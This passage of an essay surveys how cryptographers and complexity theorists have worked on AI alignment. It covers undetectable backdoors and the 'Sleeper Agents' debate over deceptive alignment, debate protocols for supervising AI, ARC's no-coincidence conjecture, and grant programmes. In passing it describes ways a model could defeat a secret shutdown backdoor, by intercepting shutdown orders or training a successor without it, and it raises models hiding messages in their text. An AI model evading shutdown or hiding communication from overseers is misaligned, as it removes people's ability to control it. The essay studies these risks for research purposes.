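A sceptic can accept every theorem about backdoors and still doubt that the results matter for deceptive alignment. The theorems show that a clever enough attacker can hide a backdoor, but ordinary training involves no attacker who would build a signature scheme or an obfuscated pseudorandom function. In its post, ARC agrees that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce something so precise.

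"Sleeper Agents" met a similar objection, which the blogger thezvi reports at length in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*. Quintin Pope said that the models had learned what their trainers taught them. He argued that a model trained to be deceptive has little bearing on one that becomes deceptive by accident, because the causes are completely different. Dan Hendrycks found it easy to believe that malicious people would poison training data, but harder to believe that a backdoor would arise naturally.

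Hubinger called this a fine objection, but said that if developers cannot remove deception once it exists, they can rely only on arguments that it is unlikely to arise. He thinks the evidence for those arguments is weak. Joshua Clymer added that the experiments had weakened one of these arguments. Some people had expected training to remove deception because checking for a trigger is unnecessary work, but large models kept the check after reinforcement learning.

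"Sleeper Agents" also concedes that training is unlikely to naturally produce a backdoor unrelated to the model's performance in training. It suggests that deception might arise if the deceptive reasoning itself made the model perform well. The 2022 signature check and ARC's punctured function are both unrelated to training performance, so even researchers who worry about deceptive alignment do not expect training to produce them.

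ARC replies that a network can hide its workings without formal cryptography. Researchers still can't read most trained networks to any large extent, so these networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense. This is a reasonable argument for taking the problem seriously, but the theorem adds little to it, because the theorem's guarantee covers every efficient tool, while a network that is hard to read today may become readable with better tools.

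The work of Bogdanov and colleagues is a stronger reply, because the cryptographic hardness it describes does not depend on an attacker planting a backdoor. Under standard assumptions, every network of the type they study contains pairs of different inputs that give almost the same output but that no efficient algorithm can find. However, the hardness comes from the random first layer, which stays frozen during training. The result shows that a network can contain such hardness, but leaves open whether training would ever create or use it.

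Kaneko proves that labelled examples cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. This seems to help the sceptic only in part, because a rule can be easy to learn and still impossible to set off. "Misbehave if the prompt contains two numbers whose product is RSA-2048" is a simple rule, but a defender who knew it could still be unable to produce the two numbers. Kaneko makes the same distinction and claims only that a defender with enough labelled examples can recover the rule. In deceptive alignment there would be no such examples, because the model would have worked out its own trigger without seeing one in training.

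The sceptic is therefore right that the theorems give no estimate of how likely deception is, but they do limit the assurance anyone can offer. No efficient inspection can certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor, so a convincing certificate has to use something more specific, such as the type of model or a record of its training. ARC proposes variants of the game that add such specifics. In one, the original function would have to be learned from a dataset. In another, the attacker would have limited computing power. In a third, the defender would see every step of the attacker's computation, much as a developer can watch a training run.

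## What happened when theorists were recruited into alignment?

Most of the theorists in this history chose their own problems, but from 2022 an AI company, a philanthropic funder and the British government each paid theorists to work on alignment. None of the three set up a comparison group, so nobody knows what these theorists would have proved if they hadn't been recruited.

### Two years at OpenAI

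After Aaronson told readers in the comments on his blog what might tempt him into alignment, Jan Leike of OpenAI wrote to ask whether he was serious. Aaronson decided he was, and in June 2022 he announced a one-year leave, which later became two. He worked mostly from home in Texas, on what was then OpenAI's Superalignment team.

Aaronson's job was to find out what, if anything, complexity theory could contribute to alignment, and he started with three possible projects. One was a theory of learning in environments where a single wrong move can be fatal. Another was to define what counts as an explanation of a network's output and work out how hard explanations are to find. The third was to determine how far a weak agent can verify a strong one. Recognising a good picture of a cat is easier than producing one, but the gap is much smaller than the exponential gap that theorists expect between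 checking and solving the hardest problems in NP. Aaronson hoped to prove something about such modest gaps, and about whether debate could widen them.

Verification was what his colleagues cared about most, because they hoped to apply theorems such as IP = PSPACE to debate.

Aaronson's best-known result, the watermark, was not among the three projects. When he reviewed his alignment work in October 2025, he reported no theorem about dangerous environments and said of debate only that he still hoped to do something exciting. On what a theorist can do for alignment in general, he said, "I still don't feel like I have any systematic answer", and offered "a collection of vignettes" instead.

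Aaronson, a leading complexity theorist, had two years at OpenAI and the freedom to work as he chose. He quickly produced something useful but made little visible progress on the problem OpenAI most wanted him to solve. That problem may still have suited theory, since Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published their theorem on doubly-efficient debate in 2023, in the middle of his leave. The public record is also incomplete, because Aaronson had signed a non-disclosure agreement. He raised the possibility that OpenAI had hired him for show. He wrote that he could not disprove this, but that the safety researchers had discussed his questions in enough detail to persuade him otherwise.

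### Problems without theorems

Several of the vignettes are problems Aaronson would like someone to formalise. One is whether a watermark could be embedded in the ideas of a text and not just its wording, so that it would survive translation into French and back.

Aaronson also suggests that a developer could plant a backdoor for a good purpose, as a secret shutdown command that the model cannot find in its own weights. The model could still defeat the command without finding it, by wrapping itself in a program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown order or by training a successor that lacks the backdoor. He therefore wants a definition of an "unremovable" backdoor, one that a model could remove only by losing more of its abilities than it would accept. The 2022 definitions of undetectability do not cover unremovability.

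Another problem is generalisation. Classical learning theory explains why a model that does well on its training examples should do well on new examples from the same source. It explains little about a model that behaves well in tests but badly after release, because the inputs it fails on come from a different source. Aaronson thinks that, from a certain perspective, this is the alignment problem.

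### A consulting shop in Austin

Aaronson now runs a group on theory and alignment at the University of Texas at Austin, funded by a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. In December 2025 he advertised for doctoral students and for two-year postdoctoral fellows to start in autumn 2026. He also asked alignment researchers to send him problems, because he would like the group to be "a sort of theory consulting shop". He says that finding good problems is the central difficulty of his alignment work.

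The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has already supplied two. Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture, roughly that a very surprising property of a network always has a reason someone could check, was hard even to pose for random neural networks. Many random networks give nearly the same output whatever the input, so there is nothing to explain. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, worked out which ones avoid this. For networks with random Gaussian weights that are exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs on different inputs become uncorrelated exactly when the function σ that each neuron applies satisfies

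E[σ(x)] = 0, where x is a standard Gaussian random number.

The common ReLU function fails this test because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Subtracting that constant makes it pass. (Aaronson's post gives the constant as 1/√π, apparently a slip.) The paper makes Christiano's conjecture meaningful for something closer to a real model, but does not settle it.

The other problem came from Eric Neyman at ARC, who wants to know how much it helps to have a record of a model's training as well as its final weights, and whether a short summary of that record would help as much. In the formal version, x is the training data and random numbers, and f(x) is the trained model, which is much shorter than x. Neyman asks whether there is always an easily computed digest of x, about as long as f(x), that makes the same properties of the model easy to compute as x does.

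Aaronson found a possible counterexample in the mathematics of RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two secret primes p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder of b^x on division by N. Anyone who knows x can also compute the remainder of c^x for any other number c. The remainder of x on division by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest that can replace x in this computation. If N is 33, then (p − 1)(q − 1) is 2 × 10 = 20. Dividing 1,000,003 by 20 leaves remainder 3, so c^1,000,003 and c^3 leave the same remainder on division by 33 for every c that shares no factor with 33. But nobody knows how to compute this digest, or another short one that works, without factoring N. It is very uncertain whether real training is anything like this, but if it is, developers would have to keep the full record.

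### Debate, four years later

The best theorems to come out of Austin so far are about debate, the subject OpenAI had in mind in 2022. Jiawei Li, whom Aaronson's grant supports, and Zhiyang Xun, also at Austin, helped repair the main theorem on prover-estimator debate. Their later paper with colleagues, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

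Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published studies support some assumption, and names 66 that do. If her main claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice had named only 50 studies, a single error could leave her without a majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too fragile. If he shows that it is, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim and the debate continues there, until it reaches something a person can judge.

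The measure of fragility is called fractional block sensitivity, and it comes from query complexity, the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. Write ρ for its value, which is about 4 when Alice names 66 studies. For any agreed rule that combines subclaims into a conclusion, a standard optimisation method gives both ρ and the probabilities with which Bob should pick each subclaim. He then catches a false claim with probability at least

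1/ρ^d

in a debate with d levels. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 this is 1/64, so 300 repetitions would miss the lie less than 1% of the time. Checking every subclaim at the bottom of the same tree would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million.

Li and colleagues' protocol gives Bob a single strategy that works against every Alice and on every question, whereas in prover-estimator debate his winning strategy depended on Alice's and the guarantee held only on average over many questions. They also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least about ρ^d queries on such a problem. Debate theorists who want to handle more fragile arguments will therefore have to assume something about how people judge.

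This is a clear success on a problem that the safety community posed. It is weaker evidence about recruitment than it might seem, because co-author Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind had worked on debate for years and had helped write the protocol that this one improves on. The grant paid for a theorist's time, but the problem was already well formulated when the theorist joined.

### The Alignment Project

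The British government tried recruitment on a larger scale. On 30 July 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a global fund of over £15 million. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and the government also offered up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon. The government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, invited people from fields that "may have never considered this topic before". In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, institute staff wrote that they had deliberately picked areas they thought the safety community underrated. They also admitted that many of the questions concerned debate and similar methods because their own team had worked on those.

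Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60, or about 7.5% of all applications. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the first awards to 20 February 2026 and places the projects in eight countries.

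By then new backers had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI said it wanted outside researchers to do foundational work that did not share its own assumptions, in case the dominant methods fail to scale. It named computational complexity theory among the topics. In February the official figure of £27 million referred to the money available, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described it as the sum awarded in the first round, to "over 60" projects, which would make the average grant a little under £450,000.

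It is harder to tell how much went to theorists. The institute highlighted three projects: an AI system from the non-profit LawZero that is designed to be safe, work on economic incentives led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, and a more predictable training method from Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds two more, Ben Van Roy's mathematical model of how training produces misaligned systems and John Duchi's study of the data needed to capture people's preferences. None of these five projects is in cryptography or complexity theory. A paper in both fields, by Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi at MIT, lists a sixth award in its acknowledgements. These six awards show only that cryptographers received at least one, and a proper count would require classifying every entry on the institute's list of awardees.

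Theorists had more influence on the advisory board, where they held two of seven seats. One was Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, who supports provable guarantees because a solution must hold up when an AI system optimises against it. The other was Goldwasser, who told the AI Security Institute that such guarantees are fundamental because AI is an attractive target for attackers, a cryptographer's reason that has changed little since 2022.

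### Backdoor theorems as grant questions

The part of the research agenda on complexity theory lists backdoors as a topic of its own and recommends the theorists' papers as reading. UK AISI also turned what those papers had left open into questions that an applicant could propose to answer:

| Known result | Question for applicants |
|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022: a supplier can hide a backdoor from every efficient test | When is defence possible, and does the answer change if the model is a small circuit that calls on less well understood parts? |
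| Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025: a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it | Can anyone improve on their formal definition of a defence? |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2024: if a class of functions is easy to learn, it is easy to defend | Is there a natural class that is easy to defend but hard to learn? |
| Only the key holder can use a well-made backdoor | Could a developer use one to stop a model from considering harmful plans? |

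The bank and its dishonest supplier have disappeared. The agenda combines the safety community's worry about deceptive alignment with the cryptographers' definitions.

The question about small circuits is probably the most useful for people who inspect real models. Most encryption needs a large circuit. If researchers could show that a model's top-level logic is small, there might be no room in it for something like a signature check, and the 2022 theorem might not apply. But the parts that logic calls on could still hide a signature check. A theorist with no interest in AI could start right away on the question about defending and learning, because it reads like an ordinary open problem in learning theory.

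### First results

The work of Chen and colleagues shows how the institute's agenda can shape a theorem. Two of its staff, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, argued in 2025 that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, and so allows for an oracle such as a human expert. Chen and colleagues set out to meet this requirement with a single prover. Besides their result on computations that tolerate a few wrong answers, they prove a result for oracles with a simple algebraic form that needs only one query.

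In that protocol the prover encodes its list of questions as a polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question and G(2) the second, and encodes the answers as another polynomial F. If every answer is right, then

F(z) = O(G(z))

at every point z of a very large finite number system, where O is the oracle. If any answer is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials, which can agree on no more points than their degree. The prover commits to both polynomials before the verifier picks z at random. With a degree of a trillion and 2^128 points to choose from, a false answer survives with probability below one in 10^26.

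The method works for a database, which anyone can convert into a polynomial of this kind, but not for a human expert, because a random z almost never corresponds to a real question, the same obstacle as with IP = PSPACE. The result about tolerating errors therefore matters more for tasks that depend on people. No one has yet applied either protocol to a real task. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem which realistic cases of AI supervision are robust enough.

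The paper appeared in July 2026, five months after the awards, so the MIT group may well have started before the money came. In the same month Bogdanov and colleagues, one of whom is also at MIT, published their statistically undetectable backdoor, along with a small experiment in which the planted secret came hundreds of millions of times closer to a perfect collision than anything three standard search methods found. Their funding includes money from Canadian, European and American research agencies and a gift from the Renaissance Philanthropy Fund, but none from the Alignment Project. These two papers are the closest comparison in the record. Both groups proved alignment-relevant theorems, but the group with alignment money worked on supervising AI, while the other worked on dishonest model trainers, the cryptographers' original worry. The grant may have affected the choice of question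 more than the chance of a useful result, but two papers are weak evidence.

Alignment money has also supported cryptography with only a faint connection to AI. Miranda Christ, now at MIT, lists the Alignment Project among her funders for *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (Christ, Korten and colleagues, November 2026), possibly through the same grant as Kalai's. A Merkle tree compresses a long list into a short fingerprint. Someone who holds the fingerprint can check any of the list's n entries by computing about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries. Christ and colleagues prove that, for a verifier that makes no random choices, no scheme built only from a hash function can do much better. They motivate the question with Bitcoin, web browsers and the programming tool Git. Chen and colleagues use a hash tree of this kind to stop the prover from changing its answers,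 so the theorem has some bearing on their protocol. But cryptographers had wanted to solve this problem for decades and would surely have gone on trying without a safety grant.

### A second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer. By August the institute said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The change matters for recruitment because newcomers need time. The institute held an alignment workshop in October 2025, where Aaronson gave his talk remotely and advertised his positions. The first round's deadline had passed seven weeks earlier, so any theorist the workshop persuaded has not yet had a chance to apply.

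The institute could still find out whether its money made a difference. Forty-one applicants were shortlisted but not funded, and their proposals were presumably not much worse than the winners'. Following both groups for a few years and counting who still worked on alignment would give better evidence than anything available now. The published papers cannot show whether the grants made a difference, because a theorist who wanted to work on alignment enough to write a proposal might have worked on it without a grant.

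### Hiring at the Alignment Research Center

ARC recruits more cautiously. In late 2025 it was seeking graduate students and postdocs in mathematics, theoretical computer science, machine learning theory or theoretical physics for ten-week research visits in Berkeley, and it planned to offer full-time jobs to those who suited the work. Unlike Aaronson in 2022, they would have a specific problem to work on when they arrived. ARC was trying to estimate the average output of a circuit or neural network from its structure, at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs.

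A ten-week trial is a small commitment for both sides, and ARC's theorems on backdoors show that theorists there can meet the standards of a theory conference. However, ARC keeps the visitors who make progress on its kind of problem during the trial, so the success of its staff is weak evidence about how a typical complexity theorist would do. It would help to know how many visitors leave after ten weeks and what they work on next.

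### Boaz Barak at OpenAI

Barak's case is different because the move changed the kind of work he did. He co-authored "On the (im)possibility of obfuscating programs", which introduced the scrambling method that Kalavasis and colleagues later used to hide backdoors. By 2024 he was working on safety at OpenAI while keeping a post at Harvard. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites him as a co-author of "Deliberative alignment", a 2024 experimental machine learning paper on training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. He also became a public voice on alignment. OpenAI had no published alignment agenda in 2025, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which points readers to Barak's personal views instead.

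Barak's impossibility result on watermarks also came out in 2024, so he had not given up proofs. But a company that trains large models has many urgent problems that don't need a theorem, and a good theorist can be useful on those too. Recruiting theorists may therefore produce fewer theorems than people hope, though counting theorems would undervalue what Barak did. His contribution to "Deliberative alignment" is hard to judge from outside because the paper has more than ten authors.

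## Is it better to recruit theorists, leave them alone or bring them problems?

Recruitment since 2022 has had mixed results. The safety community could instead let theorists work on their own problems, or give them precise questions from alignment without asking them to change fields.

### The case for recruiting

Supporters of recruiting suspect that researchers drift towards problems they can solve. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and changes subject. Bob works on debate, produces some small results and keeps his funding. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but not whether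 it matters, so the field gradually fills with researchers like him.

If Wentworth is right, the problem should be worse among theorists left alone, because their conferences reward a good proof whether or not it helps with alignment. Watermarking fits Wentworth's description well, since Aaronson found it when he wanted a project that theory could contribute to.

Wentworth would recruit people who can make progress on the hard problems and give them a community mostly separate from the current field. He thinks such progress takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. A complexity theorist could accept his diagnosis and still doubt that he would want to recruit her. He has physicists in mind more than cryptographers, and says that a doctorate in almost any other technical field gives less general skill. He also uses debate as his example of an easy problem, though theorists have arguably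 done their best alignment work on it.

Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, was more welcoming. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving and Srinivas, 2025), an exchange on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, he said the Alignment Project aimed to get more complexity theorists working on safety, including people new to the subject.

### The case for leaving them alone

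Aaronson comes closest to this position, although he also recruits theorists and asks for problems. In his slides from May 2023, he advises, "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!" He says scientists need something external that can show them when they are wrong. By that standard, it makes sense to work on tractable problems, because researchers can tell whether they have made progress. When a reader later suggested that alignment was a lost cause, Aaronson replied that he and his students hoped to make a difference, and that otherwise "at least we'll go down having done some nice research".

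Two reviewers of Wentworth's post defend parts of this view. One says much of what he calls streetlighting is correctly choosing tractable problems. The other, who liked the post, thinks people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the whole problem.

The history of backdoors and pseudorandom codes supports leaving theorists alone. Cryptographers chose good definitions because they had decades of practice, and a grant officer in 2021 would have had little reason to ask for a paper about backdoors in a loan-approval model.

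The strength of this argument depends on what kind of problem alignment is. In an October 2025 keynote, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving describes two possible worlds and says that nobody knows which one we are in. In "Adversaria", a capable AI finds and exploits any gap between what its developers specified and what they meant. In "Basinland", a model that is close enough to aligned tends to become more so, and developers mainly have to steer training into the right region. Cryptographers' habit of planning for the worst case suits Adversaria. In Basinland, understanding how training behaves would matter more, and cryptographers have little reason to study that.

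### The case for bringing them problems

In the same keynote, Irving argues for translating alignment problems into the language of each discipline and saying what each formal version captures and misses, because well-posed problems motivate scientists and many of alignment's core concepts are still fuzzy. He estimates that all alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches, so a new angle might change a lot. A proof that alignment is fundamentally hard would also be useful, because governments could take it into account.

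The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had some success with precise goals. ARC's *Competing with sampling* credits most of the center's unusually fast progress in 2025 to the more concrete aim of estimating a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Winer describes this work as "great for parcelling out to academics", since each can take the kind of function they already understand. Other parts of ARC's agenda are not ready to hand out. ARC would like to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but Winer says nobody has turned this goal into a well-defined conjecture.

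### A reason for every coincidence

Paul Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture is the best test of this approach, because ARC stated it precisely and pitched it directly to complexity theorists. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggests that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation, even if they could not find a proof.

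The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Eric Neyman wrote in February 2025, turns this into a question about circuits. ARC first considered circuits with a single output bit, and counted it as a coincidence if the output was always 1. This failed for two reasons. Many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, so the coincidence isn't surprising. A checker could also run the circuit on a few random inputs, without needing any explanation. Longer outputs solved the second problem but not the first. ARC then switched to reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Random reversible circuits scramble their inputs thoroughly, which seems to solve both problems.

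In the final version, a reversible circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs of this kind, and each has about a 2^(−n) chance of giving such an output. The chance that none of them does is therefore roughly

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, there are about a million inputs and a thousand expected hits, and the chance of no hits is around 10^−445. But some circuits do satisfy P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and anyone who notices this can see why P holds.

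The conjecture is that an efficient checker V exists which reads a circuit and an explanation, where the explanation's length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit, and for which:

- if a circuit has property P, V accepts some explanation for it
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no explanation.

If the 99% were 100%, this would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever no input makes a logical formula true, a short proof can show it. Most theorists think that claim is false. To see the connection, we can take any formula on n bits and build a circuit that leaves its last n bits alone if the first n bits make the formula true, and flips them otherwise. This circuit has property P exactly when no input makes the formula true, so a short proof of P would also be a short proof of that.

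Because 1% of exceptions are allowed, V can accept good reasons that fall short of proofs. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. The expected number of distinct hits is now only one, so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V would probably have to accept "this circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged" as an explanation, even though most such circuits don't satisfy P.

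ARC wants the answer because its research assumes that surprising behaviour in a neural network always has a structural reason. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it may lose confidence in that assumption and change direction. Neyman reports that the reason was obvious in experiments with small circuits. That is weak evidence about large circuits, where a mechanism could be much harder to find.

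Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that when a circuit or network has such an unlikely property, it may by default be for "some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". But he likes the question, because either answer would tell researchers something new about how far they can hope to understand a model from its weights. Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of the structure it is looking for, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

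### The neural network version

Real models are not reversible circuits. For random neural networks, the question makes sense only if the function σ that each neuron applies averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, show why by following two inputs through a very wide network. If their values are uncorrelated at one layer, their correlation at the next is

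E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²], where z is a standard Gaussian random number.

For the common ReLU function this is 1/π, or about 0.32, so even unrelated inputs start to look alike. A correlation of 0.5 between two inputs rises to 0.61, then 0.68, and eventually close to 1, at which point the network hardly distinguishes between them. With ReLU minus its average, the correlation instead falls from 0.5 to 0.43 to 0.36 and on towards 0. Tanh also passes the test.

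Aaronson treats an all-negative output from a network as a stand-in for catastrophe. The network version of the conjecture concerns whether there is always a short, checkable reason when a random network never gives that output. Dunbar and Aaronson call themselves "agnostic" about the answer.

But their formal statement seems to contain a slip. It uses n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs, so there are 2^n possible inputs, each with a 2^(−n) chance of an all-negative output. The expected number of bad inputs is therefore one. If the outputs behave as though they were independent, about 37% of random networks have no bad inputs, which is the property that was supposed to be rare. No checker could accept all of those networks and still reject 99% of random ones. The slip is easy to fix, since the version in Aaronson's talk has 2n input bits, which makes the property extremely rare.

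The funding call has a different problem. UK AISI asks applicants to "prove the computational no-coincidence conjecture", but ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, which would make it impossible to prove from them. A theorist could still refute it, or find a checker that seems to work. Both examples suggest that translation is harder than it looks, even for people who are good at it.

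Theorists outside the safety community have supplied useful background. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent, which Dunbar and Aaronson cite as the reason that property P is rare. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that a random reversible circuit with L gates almost never has an equivalent with many fewer than L/(n³ log n) gates, provided L is at most exponential in n. It also settles a conjecture about the complexity of random quantum circuits. These results may help, since ARC's best guess is that compression is the way to describe structure, but they do not address ARC's conjecture.

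Direct progress on ARC's conjecture seems to have come mostly from people with links to the safety community. Three weeks after ARC's post, a reader of the Alignment Forum published *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), which proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson had a safety grant. ARC had hoped that complexity theorists would find the question "really compelling and deep", so the response after nearly two years is slightly disappointing, though responses to hard problems often take longer.

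### A digest of training

A cryptographer responded more quickly to Neyman's other question, which was whether a short digest of the training record could replace the full one. Aaronson's possible counterexample relies on the difficulty of factoring, so it would fail against a large quantum computer.

In the comments on Aaronson's post, the cryptographer Geoffroy Couteau suggested a replacement based on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Somebody publishes an encrypted key K, and the "training" process computes, under encryption, a short hash of K and the training data together. The encrypted hash stands in for the trained model. The decrypted hash would be an ideal digest, but nobody could compute it without breaking the encryption.

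Aaronson liked the idea but worried that somebody would have to choose K and keep it secret. He asked why, in machine learning, the training record wouldn't include the history of that choice. His RSA example avoids this problem because one can pick a large number at random without anyone knowing its factors.

This exchange is a small success for translation. Couteau, who had read the blog for a decade without commenting, could contribute because the question required no knowledge of AI. But it took someone thinking about the application to notice that the answer might not fit it.

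### What the natural problems left out

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a client can detect a backdoor, but a developer may care more about removing one. A bank worried about a Random Fourier Features model could draw fresh random numbers and retrain it, which would remove any backdoor without revealing whether there had been one. Retraining takes as much computation as the original training, so the practical question is whether a method that needs less computation would work.

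The UK AI Security Institute's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of its call for proposals, asks whether further training can remove backdoors. It also notes that the 2022 construction needs a network built from cosines, and asks for a more general method. The cryptographers could prove their theorem without settling either point. The same document asks how well models could hide messages in their text. Cryptographically strong methods usually need much deeper circuits than a language model has, and it is unclear whether training would ever favour them.

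A planted trigger is also different from a disposition a model learns. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving described Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and later trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it would write horribly racist poems. There was no attacker or secret key, and anyone could have found the problem by asking for a poem. Theorems about undetectable backdoors do not help here, because the good behaviour failed to carry over to a new kind of task.

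Aaronson's 2023 slides illustrate the general difficulty with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "green" and "grue" equally well. Similarly, a model that behaves well only until training ends fits the training data as well as one that always behaves well. Aaronson thinks the key to the puzzle is sparsity, roughly a preference for rules with few ingredients. Cryptographers ask what an observer can learn about an existing function, while this puzzle is about which function training will produce.

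### What each approach costs

Recruiters have to overcome distrust as well as pay salaries. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, who compares academics' suspicion of the safety community to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The article says safety research is gaining acceptance, so the distrust is probably fading. Recruits also have less time for problems they are already good at.

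Leaving theorists alone costs the safety community almost nothing, because other funders pay for the work. But the community then has to rely on whatever theorists happen to prove. Gaps like the one between detecting a backdoor and removing it may stay open for years if the existing definition works well enough for cryptographers.

Bringing problems to theorists requires only a few people, but they must know alignment well enough to see what matters and theory well enough to state it, and such people are hard to find. Winer says that the question of what ARC should align a model to is the most neglected part of its agenda, partly because few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field. A badly stated problem can also put theorists off, since someone who spends a month on a conjecture and then finds that it fails on a technicality may not want another one. Even when a problem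 is well posed, people may keep solving variants because they are tractable, after the problem has stopped being relevant to alignment.

Bringing theorists problems looks like the best use of the next grant, but it depends on some recruiting. Christiano, Irving and Neyman all had to spend years close to alignment before they could write questions that other people could use. The safety community therefore probably needs a few recruits to pose problems and many more theorists who stay where they are and solve them.

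### When AI can write the proofs

AI systems can now do much of the solving. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, TheZvi lists new lower bounds in arithmetic circuit complexity and a theorem about repeated quantum games, both part of complexity theory. The list also includes new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space, and a disproof of Connes's longstanding rigidity conjecture about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry.

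People still chose many of the questions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* says that AI's greatest mathematical successes have come on problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left thousands of them. One was the unit distance problem, a simple to explain but mathematically deep conjecture from 1946 that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that when AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture that July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge thanked a colleague for suggesting the problem.

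Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. He has left the government to co-found Resolution, a research organisation that he says is moving from building up the field "more to the machines", though it will still employ researchers. He says the leading AI companies do hardly any theory. It seems reasonable to infer from these remarks, and from his complaint about the shortage of well-posed problems, that good problem statements are becoming scarcer than proofs, though Irving doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

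If it is right, the safety community has less reason to recruit theorists for their skill at proving things and more reason to recruit them for their judgement about definitions. Theorists left alone would produce more relevant results by accident, because AI would work through their open problems faster, but only on questions somebody had already thought to ask. Translation would also become easier, because someone with a draft conjecture could use an AI to check quickly whether it fails for a boring reason, such as the 37% slip in the network version.

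Some of the work would remain hard to automate in this way. If the no-coincidence conjecture is true but unprovable, the useful result would be a good checker, and people would have to judge whether the explanations it accepts are good. AI may also learn to pose problems. In a comment on Aaronson's post, a reader shared a counterexample to the digest question that GPT-5 had suggested. Aaronson replied that the main difficulty was finding properties that depend only on the trained model, which the standard tools GPT-5 suggested would not do. But GPT-5 is now well over a year old. Irving expects models to become good at tasks that nobody can check automatically, probably within a few years, and choosing which questions to ask may be one of them.
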